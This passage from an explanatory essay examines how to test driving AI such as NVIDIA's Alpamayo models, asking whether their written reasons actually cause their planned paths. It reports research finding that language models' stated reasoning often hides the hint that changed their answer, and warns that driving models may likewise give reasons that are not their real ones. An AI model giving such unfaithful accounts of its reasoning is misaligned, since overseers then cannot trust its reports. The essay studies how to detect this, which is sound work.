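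De Haan and colleagues used interventions to repair networks as well as to diagnose them. They either had the network drive under different assumptions about which inputs matter or asked an expert what she would do in selected situations. The drawback, according to *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, is that the work grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs, each of which may or may not be a cause, already give more than a million combinations.

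### Cars that give reasons

Such mistakes would be easier to find if the car reported why it was braking. Some newer driving models produce a written reason along with each path. The best known are the Alpamayo models, which NVIDIA began releasing in January 2026.

Alpamayo 1 takes in video and produces a path and a written account of its reasoning. NVIDIA says its two main parts are a reasoning model with 8.2 billion parameters and an "action expert" with 2.3 billion, which generates the path. IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) reports that carmakers are meant to use it as a teacher for smaller models, not run it directly in their cars. NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang said Alpamayo allows cars to "explain their driving decisions".

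*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the research paper on the model, reports that the model's planning was up to 12% more accurate in difficult scenes than that of a version that produced only a path. It also reports a response time of 99 milliseconds in a test car, which is about as long as a driving controller has to respond. These are NVIDIA's own results. The gain in accuracy suggests that learning to write reasons was useful, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses those reasons as it drives. Training it to describe hazards might just have improved its ability to detect them.

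A larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, followed in August 2026. According to TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*, it can also state what it intends to do and answer questions about images. In November, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presented large models as a foundation for smaller ones that can run on a car's computer. But a small model trained to reproduce a large one's paths and reasons might produce them differently, so developers would have to test separately whether its stated reasons were its real ones.

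### Does the stated reason drive the car?

Suppose a model writes "slowing for the cyclist ahead" and plans to slow from 50 km/h to 30. Examiners can test this reason in two ways. They can keep the images but replace the sentence with "the road is clear" before the model plans its path. If the path doesn't change, the sentence probably had little influence on it. They can also remove the cyclist from the images and let the model write a new reason. If the new reason doesn't mention a cyclist but the model still plans to slow to 30, something else in the scene was making it slow down.

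Both tests need controls. A model may plan slightly different paths for the same scene, so examiners should first run the unedited scene repeatedly to see how much the planned speed normally varies. They should also make edits that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the sentence or changing the colour of a parked car. If these edits change the path as much as removing the cyclist does, the model may just be sensitive to any edit.

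Even a clear result can be hard to interpret. A model may be right to ignore the false sentence "the road is clear" in its notes, because it still detects a cyclist. The sentence would then be a poor explanation of the car's behaviour, but the car would be safer for not relying on it.

*More Than Meets the Eye?*, a 2025 paper, describes driving models trained to write out their reasoning before planning, and compares the effects of leaving out different kinds of information. Leaving out the car's own motion and route instructions greatly reduced the planning scores, but leaving out the written reasoning made only a small difference. The researchers proposed that the reasoning was mostly a by-product of training and didn't determine the plan. They tested models they had trained themselves, so other designs might give different results.

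Language models outside driving have shown a similar gap. In a 2025 paper, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked for cases where a hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. A driving model might likewise slow down because of one detail and give another as its reason.

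NVIDIA's researchers tried to reduce such mismatches by rewarding the model in training when its reasons agreed with its actions. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this improved agreement by 37%. But a reason can agree with an action without causing it, so only an intervention like the ones above can show whether the reason affects the path.

### Behaviour or mechanism?

People who think only behaviour matters can point out that we recognise intelligence in each other without inspecting brains. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, held that a robot that behaved in all essential ways like a speaker of a language would deserve as much credit as a person for knowing it. On this view, denying that a car was intelligent just because it was built differently from a person would be prejudice.

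Block agrees that this would be prejudice. He imagines Martians whose minds work quite differently from ours and says they would obviously still be intelligent. He claims only that some mechanisms, such as looking up stored replies, rule intelligence out. So a car's mechanism can count against calling it intelligent even if nobody knows exactly which mechanisms intelligence requires.

Whether it matters how the controller reaches its decisions depends on what the label is for. Road results are enough to show whether a car has fewer crashes than human drivers, however it makes its decisions. But calling its intelligence general is a prediction about what it could do in situations nobody has tested, so its mechanism matters. If the car has learned to brake for white vans rather than for people, examiners might discover this by inspecting the mechanism, and then test the car with a blue van.

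Evidence from inside the controller can also explain failures. Records of what the software had detected could show whether Waymo's cars failed to recognise the construction zones they entered or ranked another danger higher. In the case of the police officer hidden by traffic, engineers could look for signs that the network still represented her position, her order or both.

Researchers can examine the network with a probe, a small program trained to read something, such as the officer's position, from the network's internal numbers. Richens and colleagues note that a probe can uncover knowledge that doesn't show in an agent's behaviour, for instance because the agent plans badly. They also warn that the knowledge may be partly in the probe instead of the network. A stronger test is to change the internal numbers so that they place the officer somewhere else, and see whether the planned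 path changes to match.

Inspecting the network can't replace driving tests, since a car may represent the officer perfectly and still drive past her. It also can't replace tests on tasks other than driving, even if engineers find that part of the network works on many kinds of patterns besides those on roads.
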